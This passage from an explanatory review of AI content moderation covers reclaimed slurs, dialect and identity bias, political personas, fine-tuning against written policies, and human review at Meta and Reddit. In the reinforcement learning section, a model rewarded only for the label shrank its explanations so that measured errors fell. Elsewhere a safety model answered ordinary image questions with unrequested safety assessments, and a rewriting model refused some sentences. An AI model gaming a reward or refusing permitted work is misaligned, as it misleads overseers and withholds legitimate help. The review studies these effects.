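With 100 posts per slur, the margin of error on a model's accuracy for one slur is about ten percentage points. The labels are a more serious problem, because the annotators agreed little on whether a slur was reclaimed at all (alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word). The models' agreement with the annotators was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word.

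This matters for the audit's claim that models fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. If the annotators agree no more than chance would predict, the majority label is close to noise and no model can match it reliably. The low n-word scores are therefore weak evidence about the models. Llama Guard 3's high flagging rates for reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word are somewhat better evidence, as is the mismatch between Perspective's scores and the annotators' wishes.

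The label "derogatory" is also too broad. Chance and Chang used it for every post that the annotators did not consider reclaimed, but the annotators had seen the f-word used to mean a cigarette and the b-word used to mean a dog. If a model correctly classed either use as harmless, no correct label was available.

Some systems were built for tasks other than judging whether a slur is derogatory. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and WildGuard classifies requests to a chatbot as harmful or not. Chance and Chang counted "unsafe" and "harmful" as "derogatory", so a correct flag for some other harm in the post would count as a mistake about the slur. They acknowledge that their results do not show that these systems fail at the tasks they were built for.

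The second prompt changed several things at once, so the audit can't show whether the gains came from the definitions or from the assumption that the author belongs to the group. The assumption could easily matter, because the annotators had made it too. A real platform can't assume this about every author, because the model would then excuse outsiders who copy the group's language.

Nearly all the models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Newer evidence suggests the difficulty remains. In Wang and Song's test of four models in September 2026, the gaps between groups in wrongful flags came largely from reclaimed slurs. In the MultiPRIDE competition, a system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 won the English task with a macro F1 of only 0.64, although the annotators' low agreement on that task (an alpha of 0.16) would limit any system's score.

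Operators are safest with an exception that depends on what the text shows, like the one in the sample policy, and with a person reviewing unclear cases. This will sometimes delay a harmless post, but the model won't have to guess who is gay or Black.

### Adding the speaker's ethnicity or dialect

Usernames, profiles and dialect can reveal a speaker's identity even if the operator doesn't mean to use it. Malik and colleagues measured how often such cues change a decision. They took 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and created two versions of each sentence for each of five ethnicities. One version stated the speaker's ethnicity, as in "The Indian person said, …". For the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. Four models then labelled every version as hateful or not.

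The table gives the share of decisions that changed from the original sentence, for two of the five ethnicities.

| Model | African American, stated | British, stated | African American, dialect | British, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

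The study had no paraphrase control, but the British versions can partly serve as one. In three of the four models, rewriting a sentence in British dialect changed more decisions than rewriting it in African American English, so most of the dialect effect probably comes from the rewriting itself. The effect of stating who is speaking is harder to dismiss in Llama 3 8B, which changed its decisions almost twice as often when told the speaker was African American as when told the speaker was British.

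Some rewrites also changed the meaning. In one hateful original, the writer talked about wanting to shoot children. The British version replaced this with "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", and the model labelled it not hateful. In another 372 cases, about 2.5% of the dialect set, the rewriting model refused, and its refusal took the place of the sentence.

The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number. Malik and colleagues found that harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" when marked as African American or Jamaican than when marked as British, Indian or Singaporean. The flip rates in the table don't show this.

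These models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer study of chatbots suggests that stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects on a model. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was instead written in African American English or Singaporean English.

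Refusing a request is different from moderating a post, and the dialect appeared only in a short, very informal instruction ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so informality may explain part of the effect. But the result is a good reason to test stated identity and dialect separately. (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries activation steering against dialect bias, instead of a change to the prompt.)

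Platforms often know where a post came from. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) told two older models which country a post came from and compared their answers with those of annotators in that country. For FlanT5-XXL, agreement rose in all five countries tested. GPT-3.5 matched annotators in the United States, Britain and Australia better than those in South Africa and Singapore. Telling the models what percentage of people had called a post hateful also changed their answers. An operator that tells the model how many users reported a post may therefore let an organised group get it removed.

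A team can test how speaker information affects its own system by running each post in four versions: with no information about the author, with a statement that the author belongs to the group the post refers to, with a statement that the author does not, and with an irrelevant detail such as the year the author joined. The decision on an ambiguous slur may change with membership if the policy makes membership relevant, but the decision on "Immigrants are vermin" should be the same in all four versions. The irrelevant detail is the control, as in the test of a fairness instruction.

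### Political personas

Two 2025 studies by overlapping teams seem to disagree about whether a persona's politics affects decisions on hate speech. Both began with 200,000 short invented descriptions of people. The researchers had a model answer a 62-item political questionnaire as each person, picked out the most extreme personas, then had the model judge content in those roles.

*The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) tested one small model, Idefics3, with 60 personas on memes and other image posts, and found that the personas had almost no effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 400 personas each and found clear partisan differences.

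Both studies measured the average kappa between personas from the same part of the political spectrum and between personas from different parts, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Model | Content | Same politics | Different politics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Idefics3 | Memes | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.012 |
| Six models | Idefics3 | Memes | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.020 |
| Six models | Llama 3.1 70B | General hate speech | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.038 |
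| Six models | Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks on political groups | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| Six models | Llama 3.1 70B | Attacks on political groups | 0.583 | 0.414 | 0.169 |

Idefics3 behaved much the same in both studies on the same kind of content. The gap grew with a larger text model, and grew far more when the posts attacked political groups. The first study was right about the case it tested, but its conclusion that political personas play a minor role in hate speech detection was too general.

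Idefics3 may also have been trained on many of the memes. Its accuracy was 91% in the one-model study and 61% in the six-model study, which left out the part of the dataset that was probably in the models' training data. But memorization doesn't explain the small gap, because the one-model study found the same pattern on memes whose labels were not public.

The 688 political posts came from Reddit, and all were hateful. The table shows how many each model identified as hateful when given a left-wing or right-wing persona.

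| Model | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more content of every kind, which a lower threshold for flagging would also cause. A lower threshold can't explain the results from the two larger models, where each persona was stricter about attacks on its own side.

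An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because Llama 3.1 70B was right about general hate speech 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% of the time with one. The political set contained no permitted posts, so the study can't show whether the personas also made the model wrongly flag more criticism of their own side. On a political forum, those wrongful flags could do as much damage as the missed attacks.

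The personas were deliberately extreme, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to a current model with a milder role. Operators are unlikely to ask for a partisan moderator, but they might well ask the model to judge a post "as a member of the community", hoping it will handle reclaimed slurs correctly. Masud and colleagues tried personas of that kind on their two older models and found that no combination of persona and model was sensitive to every group.

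Community personas have another problem that better models won't fix. Chance and colleagues recruited annotators from the communities in question, and they still disagreed about most of what they read. A model told to answer "as a Black user" has to give one of those views, and neither the operator nor the user can see which one. If a forum wants a community's view to count, it can ask members what the rule should be and write their answer into the policy, where people can read it and object.

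## Fine-tuning compared with written instructions

A prompt can only draw on what the model already knows. If a model misreads the dialect phrase "his ass" as an insult, or treats hatred of women as a personal quarrel even when the policy lists sex as a protected characteristic, a longer prompt may not help much. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can teach a dialect, or a boundary that moderators recognise but struggle to put into words. It can also teach a small, cheap model to do work that would otherwise need a large one.

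A model trained on one policy may learn it so well that it fails to apply the next one, and it may lose unrelated skills. It also learns the mistakes in its training labels, which is why the 2019 classifiers flagged so many harmless tweets in African American English.

There are two main ways to train a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given a prompt with the correct answer, and training makes that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

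### Training on one policy and testing on others

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model trained on one policy applies another. It used 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe image and an edited copy without the offending detail, such as one with a camera in place of a weapon. People labelled every image under five policies. Policy 1 permits everything, Policies 3 and 4 resemble common standards, and Policy 5 forbids even a kiss.

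The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, on one policy at a time and put the relevant policy in the prompt for each test. The scores are F1 in percent, except under Policy 1, where no image is a violation and the score is accuracy.

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Supervised, Policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
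| Reinforcement, Policy 1 | 50 | 21 | 35 | 71 | 66 |
| Supervised, Policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Reinforcement, Policy 4 | 43 | 19 | 39 | 75 | 74 |
| Supervised, Policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement, Policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

The striking result in the second row reveals little about real platforms, because every training label under Policy 1 was "safe" and the model learned to answer "safe" regardless of the prompt. With supervised training on Policy 4, a more realistic case, the model gained 3 points on that policy and lost 12 on Policy 5. With supervised training on Policy 5, it gained 14 points on that policy, and its only clear loss was 7 points on Policy 1. This is milder than the "severe accuracy drops" that Piao and colleagues describe. With so few images, differences of a few points could be chance. Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains and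 smaller losses.

Piao and colleagues also tested existing safety models under all five policies. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given only the written policy in its prompt and no extra training, averaged 48.7. LlavaGuard-7B averaged 44.2, QwenGuard-7B 32.8 and Llama Guard 22.7. The best model that Piao and colleagues trained reached 49.4, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no extra training.

QwenGuard had also lost general skills. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph and told to reply with one letter, it wrote a safety assessment of the street. It averaged 36% on four general tests of image understanding. A model that Piao and colleagues trained on the same data with reinforcement learning averaged 57%, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training.

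### How contradictory examples teach a model to read the policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training, which they call contradictory example training, so that a model could not succeed by learning one idea of harm. The model sees the same post under conflicting policies, and the correct label depends on the policy.

The invented example below has three posts and four policies, where 1 means a violation.

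| Post | Forbids only threats | Forbids comparing immigrants to animals | Forbids comparing people in any occupation to animals | Forbids any insult to any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are vermin." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dentists are vermin." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Dentists are boring." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that memorised one answer for each post could get at most 7 of the 12 labels right. A model that responded only to how strict each policy sounds could get 10 right, by permitting everything under the first three policies and flagging everything under the last. The two middle policies test for that shortcut. They are about equally strict, so a model must take into account which group each one protects to get both columns right.

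CoPE's training data has both kinds of contrast. For each subject, such as hate speech or self-harm, Chakrabarti and colleagues started with a moderately strict policy and wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict, each in different words. For some subjects, they then made three to five further versions of each policy by deleting a definition or a protected group without changing the other wording, which gave roughly 15 to 25 policies per subject. Most of the labels came from binocular labelling, the method described earlier that compares two wordings of a policy.

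The team used this data to fine-tune Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The resulting model, CoPE, reads a policy and a post and returns a 0 or 1 in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card.

### CoPE's scores

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Chakrabarti and colleagues built all the test sets except Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. They kept the test posts and test policies out of training.

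| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 |

CoPE's lead on hate speech comes from catching more of it. Its recall was 93%, compared with 78% for GPT-4o, but its precision was lower (89% compared with 97%). A platform most concerned about wrongful removals might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

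CoPE beats GPT-4o on its developers' own test sets but only ties with it on Ethos, which other researchers labelled. CoPE had probably learned some habits of the people and software that labelled the developers' test sets, which GPT-4o had no chance to learn. The tie is therefore the better guide to how CoPE would perform on someone else's policy, and it is still a good result for a model of that size.

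CoPE performed worst on harassment. GPT-4o did far worse than CoPE on that subject because it caught only 17% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether harassment is harder to judge or their data on it is less consistent.

ShieldGemma is a useful comparison because Google built it on the same base model as CoPE but trained it on a fixed list of harms. CoPE beat it by 11 points on the internal hate speech set but by only 2 on Ethos. The two models were trained on different data, so we can't attribute the gap to the contradictory examples alone. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same posts under a single policy, but Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report doing this.

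There are other reasons for caution. The lead researchers work at Zentropi, which released CoPE, so they have an interest in its success. The rival models date from 2024. The paper tests only in English and gives no scores for violent threats or drug sales, two of the seven subjects it covers. It also reports F1, which can be high even if a model rarely changes its answer when the policy changes.

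PolicyShiftGuard, the image model described earlier, provides better evidence on that last point. Training on matched pairs of policies made it far better at changing its answer when the policy changed. Variety alone may not be enough, however. DynaGuard was trained on a large set of invented policies, yet it usually kept flagging a conversation after testers deleted the rule it had broken.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from its open-weight gpt-oss models to reason about the policy before answering. It outperformed GPT-5 in OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that this kind of training can make up for a large difference in size. Nobody seems to have compared it with the leading models of late 2026 on the same test.

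### Turning a fixed policy into training data

A platform whose rules seldom change may not need to give them to a model as written instructions. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn a written policy into training data without hand labelling. Some models write questions that a user might ask a chatbot, and others write replies that follow or violate the policy. The violating replies come from models without safety training, because ordinary models often refuse to write them. A panel of models then scores every reply from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and a small model with two billion parameters is trained to predict the average score.

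The finished filter doesn't need the policy in its prompt. It scores text against all 17 of the team's rules at once and runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that are given the policy each time. On four sets of replies labelled by people, it beat general-purpose models with the policy in their prompts on two policies, matched them on a third and was competitive on the fourth.

The team built these test sets itself, and they covered chatbot replies, not social media posts. The method also moves interpretation to an earlier stage. If the panel misreads a clause, the filter learns the misreading, and correcting the policy afterwards has no effect until the team regenerates the data and retrains the filter.

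### Meta's reinforcement learning study

At Meta, Liu and colleagues studied how far reinforcement learning can reduce the need for human labels. By their account, policy staff first label a few hundred examples. Expert reviewers then train for a couple of months before producing a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

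During training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer *i* gets a reward Rᵢ. The size and direction of the update depend on

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer that scores above its group's average becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

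The reward has four equally weighted parts:

R = ¼ (R_accuracy + R_format + R_length + R_rubric).

The first part checks the final label, the second checks the layout of the answer, and the third favours explanations of a suitable length. For the fourth, another model or a person checks whether the reasoning follows the instructions and applies the policy correctly.

Liu and colleagues added the last two parts because rewarding only the label produced bad explanations. In one run, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were almost empty. Measured factual errors fell, but mainly because the model stated fewer facts. Models trained with reinforcement learning from the start tended to drift from their instructions, while those that had supervised training first kept a tidy structure but more often gave reasons that the policy did not support.

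Adding the rubric raised Qwen3 8B's F1 on one task from 0.49 to 0.61. The 95% intervals overlap, and a second model gained only half as much (0.54 to 0.60). A language model that scores explanations against a rubric can still reward a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

The most useful finding for an operator is that reinforcement learning on a few hundred labeled examples often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needed a tenth as many labels in general, and a hundredth as many with a filter that picks the most informative examples.

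For the filter, the researchers ran the model six times on each of 677 examples before training and kept the 61 on which its answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677. The formula above helps explain why. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing from that part of the reward. Finding disagreements doesn't require labels, so a team could run a model on unlabelled posts and ask people to label only those on which its answers disagree.

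The 100-fold figure comes from one task and one model. The published subset sizes don't quite add up, and the same model's F1 on the same task is much lower in the rubric experiment, presumably because the set-ups differed. Meta does not name the three tasks, but one sample question is whether the model compared two profile images correctly, so at least part of the work may concern fake accounts rather than abusive speech.

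Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes after training, and they did not compare results across groups. The missing group comparison matters because their sample prompt includes the poster's country, and an accuracy reward encourages a model to use anything that predicts the label. If reviewers removed more posts from one country, whether or not those posts broke more rules, the reward would encourage the model to treat the country as evidence for removal.

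### Rewarding equal treatment

Training can also target unequal treatment directly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) first tested how ordinary training affects bias. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions, using only conversations that mentioned no people, and then applied reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, which scores answer quality. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they named a Black or white person, or a woman or man. The model's answers improved overall, but the differences in how it treated the two groups grew.

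Part of the cause was the reward model. It gave the same answer a score about 0.24 higher, on average, when the prompt named a white person or a man. A constant preference like this does no harm during training, because the method compares answers only with others to the same prompt. If *c* is added to every score in a group, then

(rᵢ + c) − mean(r + c) = rᵢ − mean(r),

and the update stays the same. But the reward model also gave answers a small bonus under the prompt they were written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus does not cancel out, so training taught the model to tailor its answers to the group.

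The best remedy that Demir and colleagues tested compares the two sets of answers under one prompt. Let *x* be the prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man, with *y* and y′ the model's answers to each. A simple program τ swaps the gendered words in an answer, turning "she" into "he" and so on. Training then reduces

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

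where *r* is the reward model's score and E is the average over the model's answers. The first term asks whether answers written for men would score as well as answers written for women if both were about a woman. The second asks the same about a man.

This method produced the most even-handed open-ended answers, according to three language models acting as judges, with almost no loss of general quality. Every method that Demir and colleagues tried slowed the growth of the bias, but none stopped it. They also trained on a mixture that included prompts where the group should affect the answer, as it should in moderation when a policy protects some groups and not others. With that mixture, the gap in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, ended as large as with ordinary training.

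That is discouraging for moderation, where the output is usually a yes or no. A simpler method from the same study may suit moderation better. It penalises differences between the probabilities the model gives each next word under the two prompts. It did poorly on long answers, which can start the same and then diverge, but well on tests with a fixed choice of answers. A moderation label is also a fixed choice, so a team could penalise the difference in p, the probability of a violation, between two versions of a post. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* applied this idea to a toxicity classifier in 2018. As with an identity swap test, people first have to remove pairs such as "black power" and "white power".

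### Steering a model towards a dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compares activation steering with both prompting and light fine-tuning. The researchers gave six open models the first half of a tweet in African American English and two endings with the same meaning, one in that dialect and one in standard English. Across all the tweets, four of the six models usually chose the standard ending, Gemma 3 usually chose the dialect ending, and DeepSeek-R1 split about evenly. The models also labeled the sentiment of each tweet and of its standard English translation.

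For steering, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations on tweets in the dialect and on their translations. This gives a direction v_l at each layer *l*. While the model runs, they change its activations *h* at four selected layers to

h′ = h + β w_l v_l,

where w_l weights the layer by how much it affects the choice and β sets the overall strength. The hiring edit moved every text to a midpoint between two groups, but this method pushes every text towards the dialect.

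The table shows averages for the six models on a test set of 2,000 tweets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Chooses the ending that matches the dialect | Same sentiment label for the tweet and its translation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 38% | 69% |
| Instruction | 42% | 71% |
| Instruction with four worked examples | 45% | 73% |
| Light fine-tuning | 48% | 72% |
| Activation steering | 60% | 77% |

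Steering did best on both measures in every model, and the models still chose the standard ending for standard English about as often as before. However, the first column puts the plain instruction at a disadvantage, because that instruction told models to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only the meaning. Both endings mean the same thing, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have no reason to prefer either and would match the dialect about half the time. Steering pushed models directly towards matching the dialect, which raises the score.

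Labelling sentiment is closer to moderation, and on that task steering beat worked examples by only about four percentage points. Even after steering, nearly a quarter of tweets got a different label from their translations. It is also unclear whether steering a model towards the dialect would make it read "his ass" correctly or just make it more tolerant of rude language from everyone.

### Choosing between them

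Neither of these two studies of bias measured moderation decisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Piao and colleagues did, but none compared errors between groups. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that contradictory examples might reduce some biases by stopping the model from relying on cultural assumptions, but they say they haven't checked this. The examples could also increase bias, because a tool running on GPT-4 supplied most of CoPE's labels, and any attack it missed under both wordings of a policy would have entered the training data as a permitted post.

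Most operators should start with a written policy and a model that reads it, since this is easy to try and to undo. Training a model on one policy makes more sense when the rule is stable and there are so many posts that running the model is the main cost. Training may also help with an error that persists after several rewrites of the policy, if people who know the dialect or community concerned supply the new labels. In either case, the team has to compare errors by group before and after the change.

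| | Written policy with a general-purpose model | Training on one policy | Training on many conflicting policies | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | None to start, but labelled posts for testing | From about 60 labelled examples to tens of thousands | The same posts labelled under 15 to 25 policies per subject, usually by the model's maker | Thousands of paired texts |
| Time to change a rule | Minutes, plus retesting | Days to months, for new labels and retraining | Minutes, plus retesting | Same as for the model it modifies |
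| Running cost | Highest, about a cent a post for one large model | Lowest, as a small model may not need to read the policy | Low for a small model, higher if it reasons first | Same as for the model it modifies, which the operator must host |
| Effect on accuracy | Depends on the model and the detail of the policy | Usually better on that policy, sometimes worse on others | Small models can match older large ones | Little change on general tests, unknown for moderation |
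| Effect on group gaps | A fairness instruction reduced gaps in wrongful flags in one small model | Can copy bias in the labels; paired training only slowed its growth outside moderation | Not tested | Smaller gaps in hiring and sentiment labels, not tested in moderation |
| How errors are found | Labelled posts, policy flips and rewrites, which can point to a clause | Labelled posts, then a search through the training labels | Labelled posts, policy flips and rewrites | Rerunning every test with steering on and off |

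## Human review compared with written instructions

When a model still makes unfair decisions after a team improves the policy, the team usually has people check the model's decisions. But reviewers also make mistakes and may treat some groups more harshly than others, so the team has to measure their errors as it would the model's.

### How often reviewers disagree

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had 36 trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.50.

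Agreement ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Language may not be the main reason for this range, because each sample had its own three annotators. Agreement also varied within English, from 0.42 on a worldwide sample of tweets to 0.64 on a sample from the United States, so the choice of annotators or the mix of tweets probably matters a lot too.

Human reviewers disagree mostly about certain subjects. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, found that pairs of annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics and on over 90% of clear-cut ones. The annotators were recruited online and were not professional moderators.

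Reviewers who disagree about a post have often noticed the same things in it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted largely the same words as evidence. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling a post hateful, and a more precise policy can reduce that kind of disagreement for people as well as for models.

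### Disputes among Reddit moderators

*The Gray Area* examines disagreements between moderators using the public moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities, which cover 4.3 million actions over five years. It counts a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same post or comment.

Disputed cases made up 13.5% of actions, which the researchers describe as one case in seven. If that figure counts actions, the share of posts disputed is lower, because each disputed case involves at least two actions. But the logs also don't include a lot of potential disagreement, because most posts never got a second review.

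Many of the disputes were between people and simple software. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time, compared with 31% for humans. In one example, a keyword filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a list of banned transgender topics included "tren". (The paper's figures for how many disputes involved bots, 46% and 87%, don't fit together.)

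When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been moderating for 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it could also just mean that senior moderators make the final decision.

The researchers then had six language models decide which comments to approve or remove. The best, Llama 70B, scored a macro F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. Half of the cases ended in removal, so random guessing would score about 0.50.

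That result is a reason not to let a model settle disputes, but it is weak evidence that the model's judgment was worse than the moderators'. The model was scored against the last moderator's decision, which had reversed another moderator's. The communities were also mostly political and run by volunteers, and the logs end in November 2022.

### Models and reviewers on the same content

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to find content advertisers may want to avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and videos for children.

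| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

The reviewers were clearly more accurate, mostly because they flagged fewer videos wrongly, but they cost 17 to 35 times as much as the two Gemini models. The reviewers' scores are probably too high, because a senior colleague checked a sample of their finished decisions, an easier test than having someone label the videos from scratch. Whether a video shows alcohol is also a more factual question than whether a post is hateful, and the models are now old.

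The gap between models and people nearly disappears on judgments about rudeness. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, models made the same decision as Bluesky's moderation service on 84% to 91% of posts, while the human moderators, who included two of the researchers, agreed with each other on 83% to 92%. These are raw agreement rates, which chance can inflate.

A fair comparison has to judge people and models by a standard that neither of them set. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of news comments, does this for people by picking one rater per comment at random and scoring that person against the majority of the other raters. A platform could do the same with its own reviewers.

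No published study seems to compare the errors of models and reviewers group by group on the same posts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) comes close. It tests 17 models on hate speech in which identity matters, and uses labels from 55 people on 100 samples to estimate how consistent humans are.

People and machines seem to share some biases. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others, which found that both silence people who describe experiencing racism. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which posts by conservative, transgender and Black users were especially likely to be removed. Adding human review therefore may not make decisions fairer.

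### Meta's shift to language models

Meta is replacing human review with language models on a large scale. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside review companies as newer AI systems proved better than its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems are based on language models.

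Meta says that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says that Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, and that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions.

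In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they said the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

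Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also said that users can still appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Employees who handle complaints see the failures but not the correct decisions, and some have reason to fear for their jobs. Meta has an interest in showing that the change works, and it didn't explain in its statement how it defined a mistake, who judged the decisions or which languages it tested.

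### What an average error rate leaves out

Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on posts in widely spoken languages and 100 on posts in less common ones. A model judges the same posts and makes 720 mistakes in the first group and 150 in the second. Its total of 870 is 13% lower, but it makes 50% more mistakes on posts in the less common languages. This invented example shows that Meta's figure is compatible with what its employees describe.

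*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites leaked Meta documents showing that older software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

An average also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A model that makes fewer mistakes on spam and more on death threats could improve the average while making users less safe. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the same users can be harmed repeatedly.

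Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Even a rate that low can mean many wrongful removals, since 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which matters more to someone whose post Meta removed.

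### Reviewing the flags from a million posts

A numerical example shows the costs and limits of human review. Suppose a model checks a million posts, 2.7% of which break the policy, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, the scores Gemini 3.5 got on random Bluesky posts.

| | Calculation | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.027 × 1,000,000 | 27,000 |
| Violations caught | 0.67 × 27,000 | about 18,100 |
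| Posts flagged | 18,090 / 0.55 | about 32,900 |
| Wrongful flags | 32,890 − 18,090 | about 14,800 |
| Violations missed | 27,000 − 18,090 | about 8,900 |

If *F* is the number of posts to review, *k* the number of people who read each post and *s* the number of posts a person reads per hour, the work takes

H = F × k / s hours.

Tonneau and colleagues assume three reviewers per post, 100 posts per hour and a wage of $20 an hour, which they consider more generous than current practice. Reviewing all the flags would take about 990 hours and cost $19,700, or 330 hours and $6,600 with one reviewer per post. Running the model on all million posts would cost about $10,000 at a cent each, so human review of the flags is affordable by comparison.

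If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would reverse all 14,800 wrongful flags, but they would never see the 8,900 missed violations. Precision would rise from 55% to 100%, and recall would stay at 67%.

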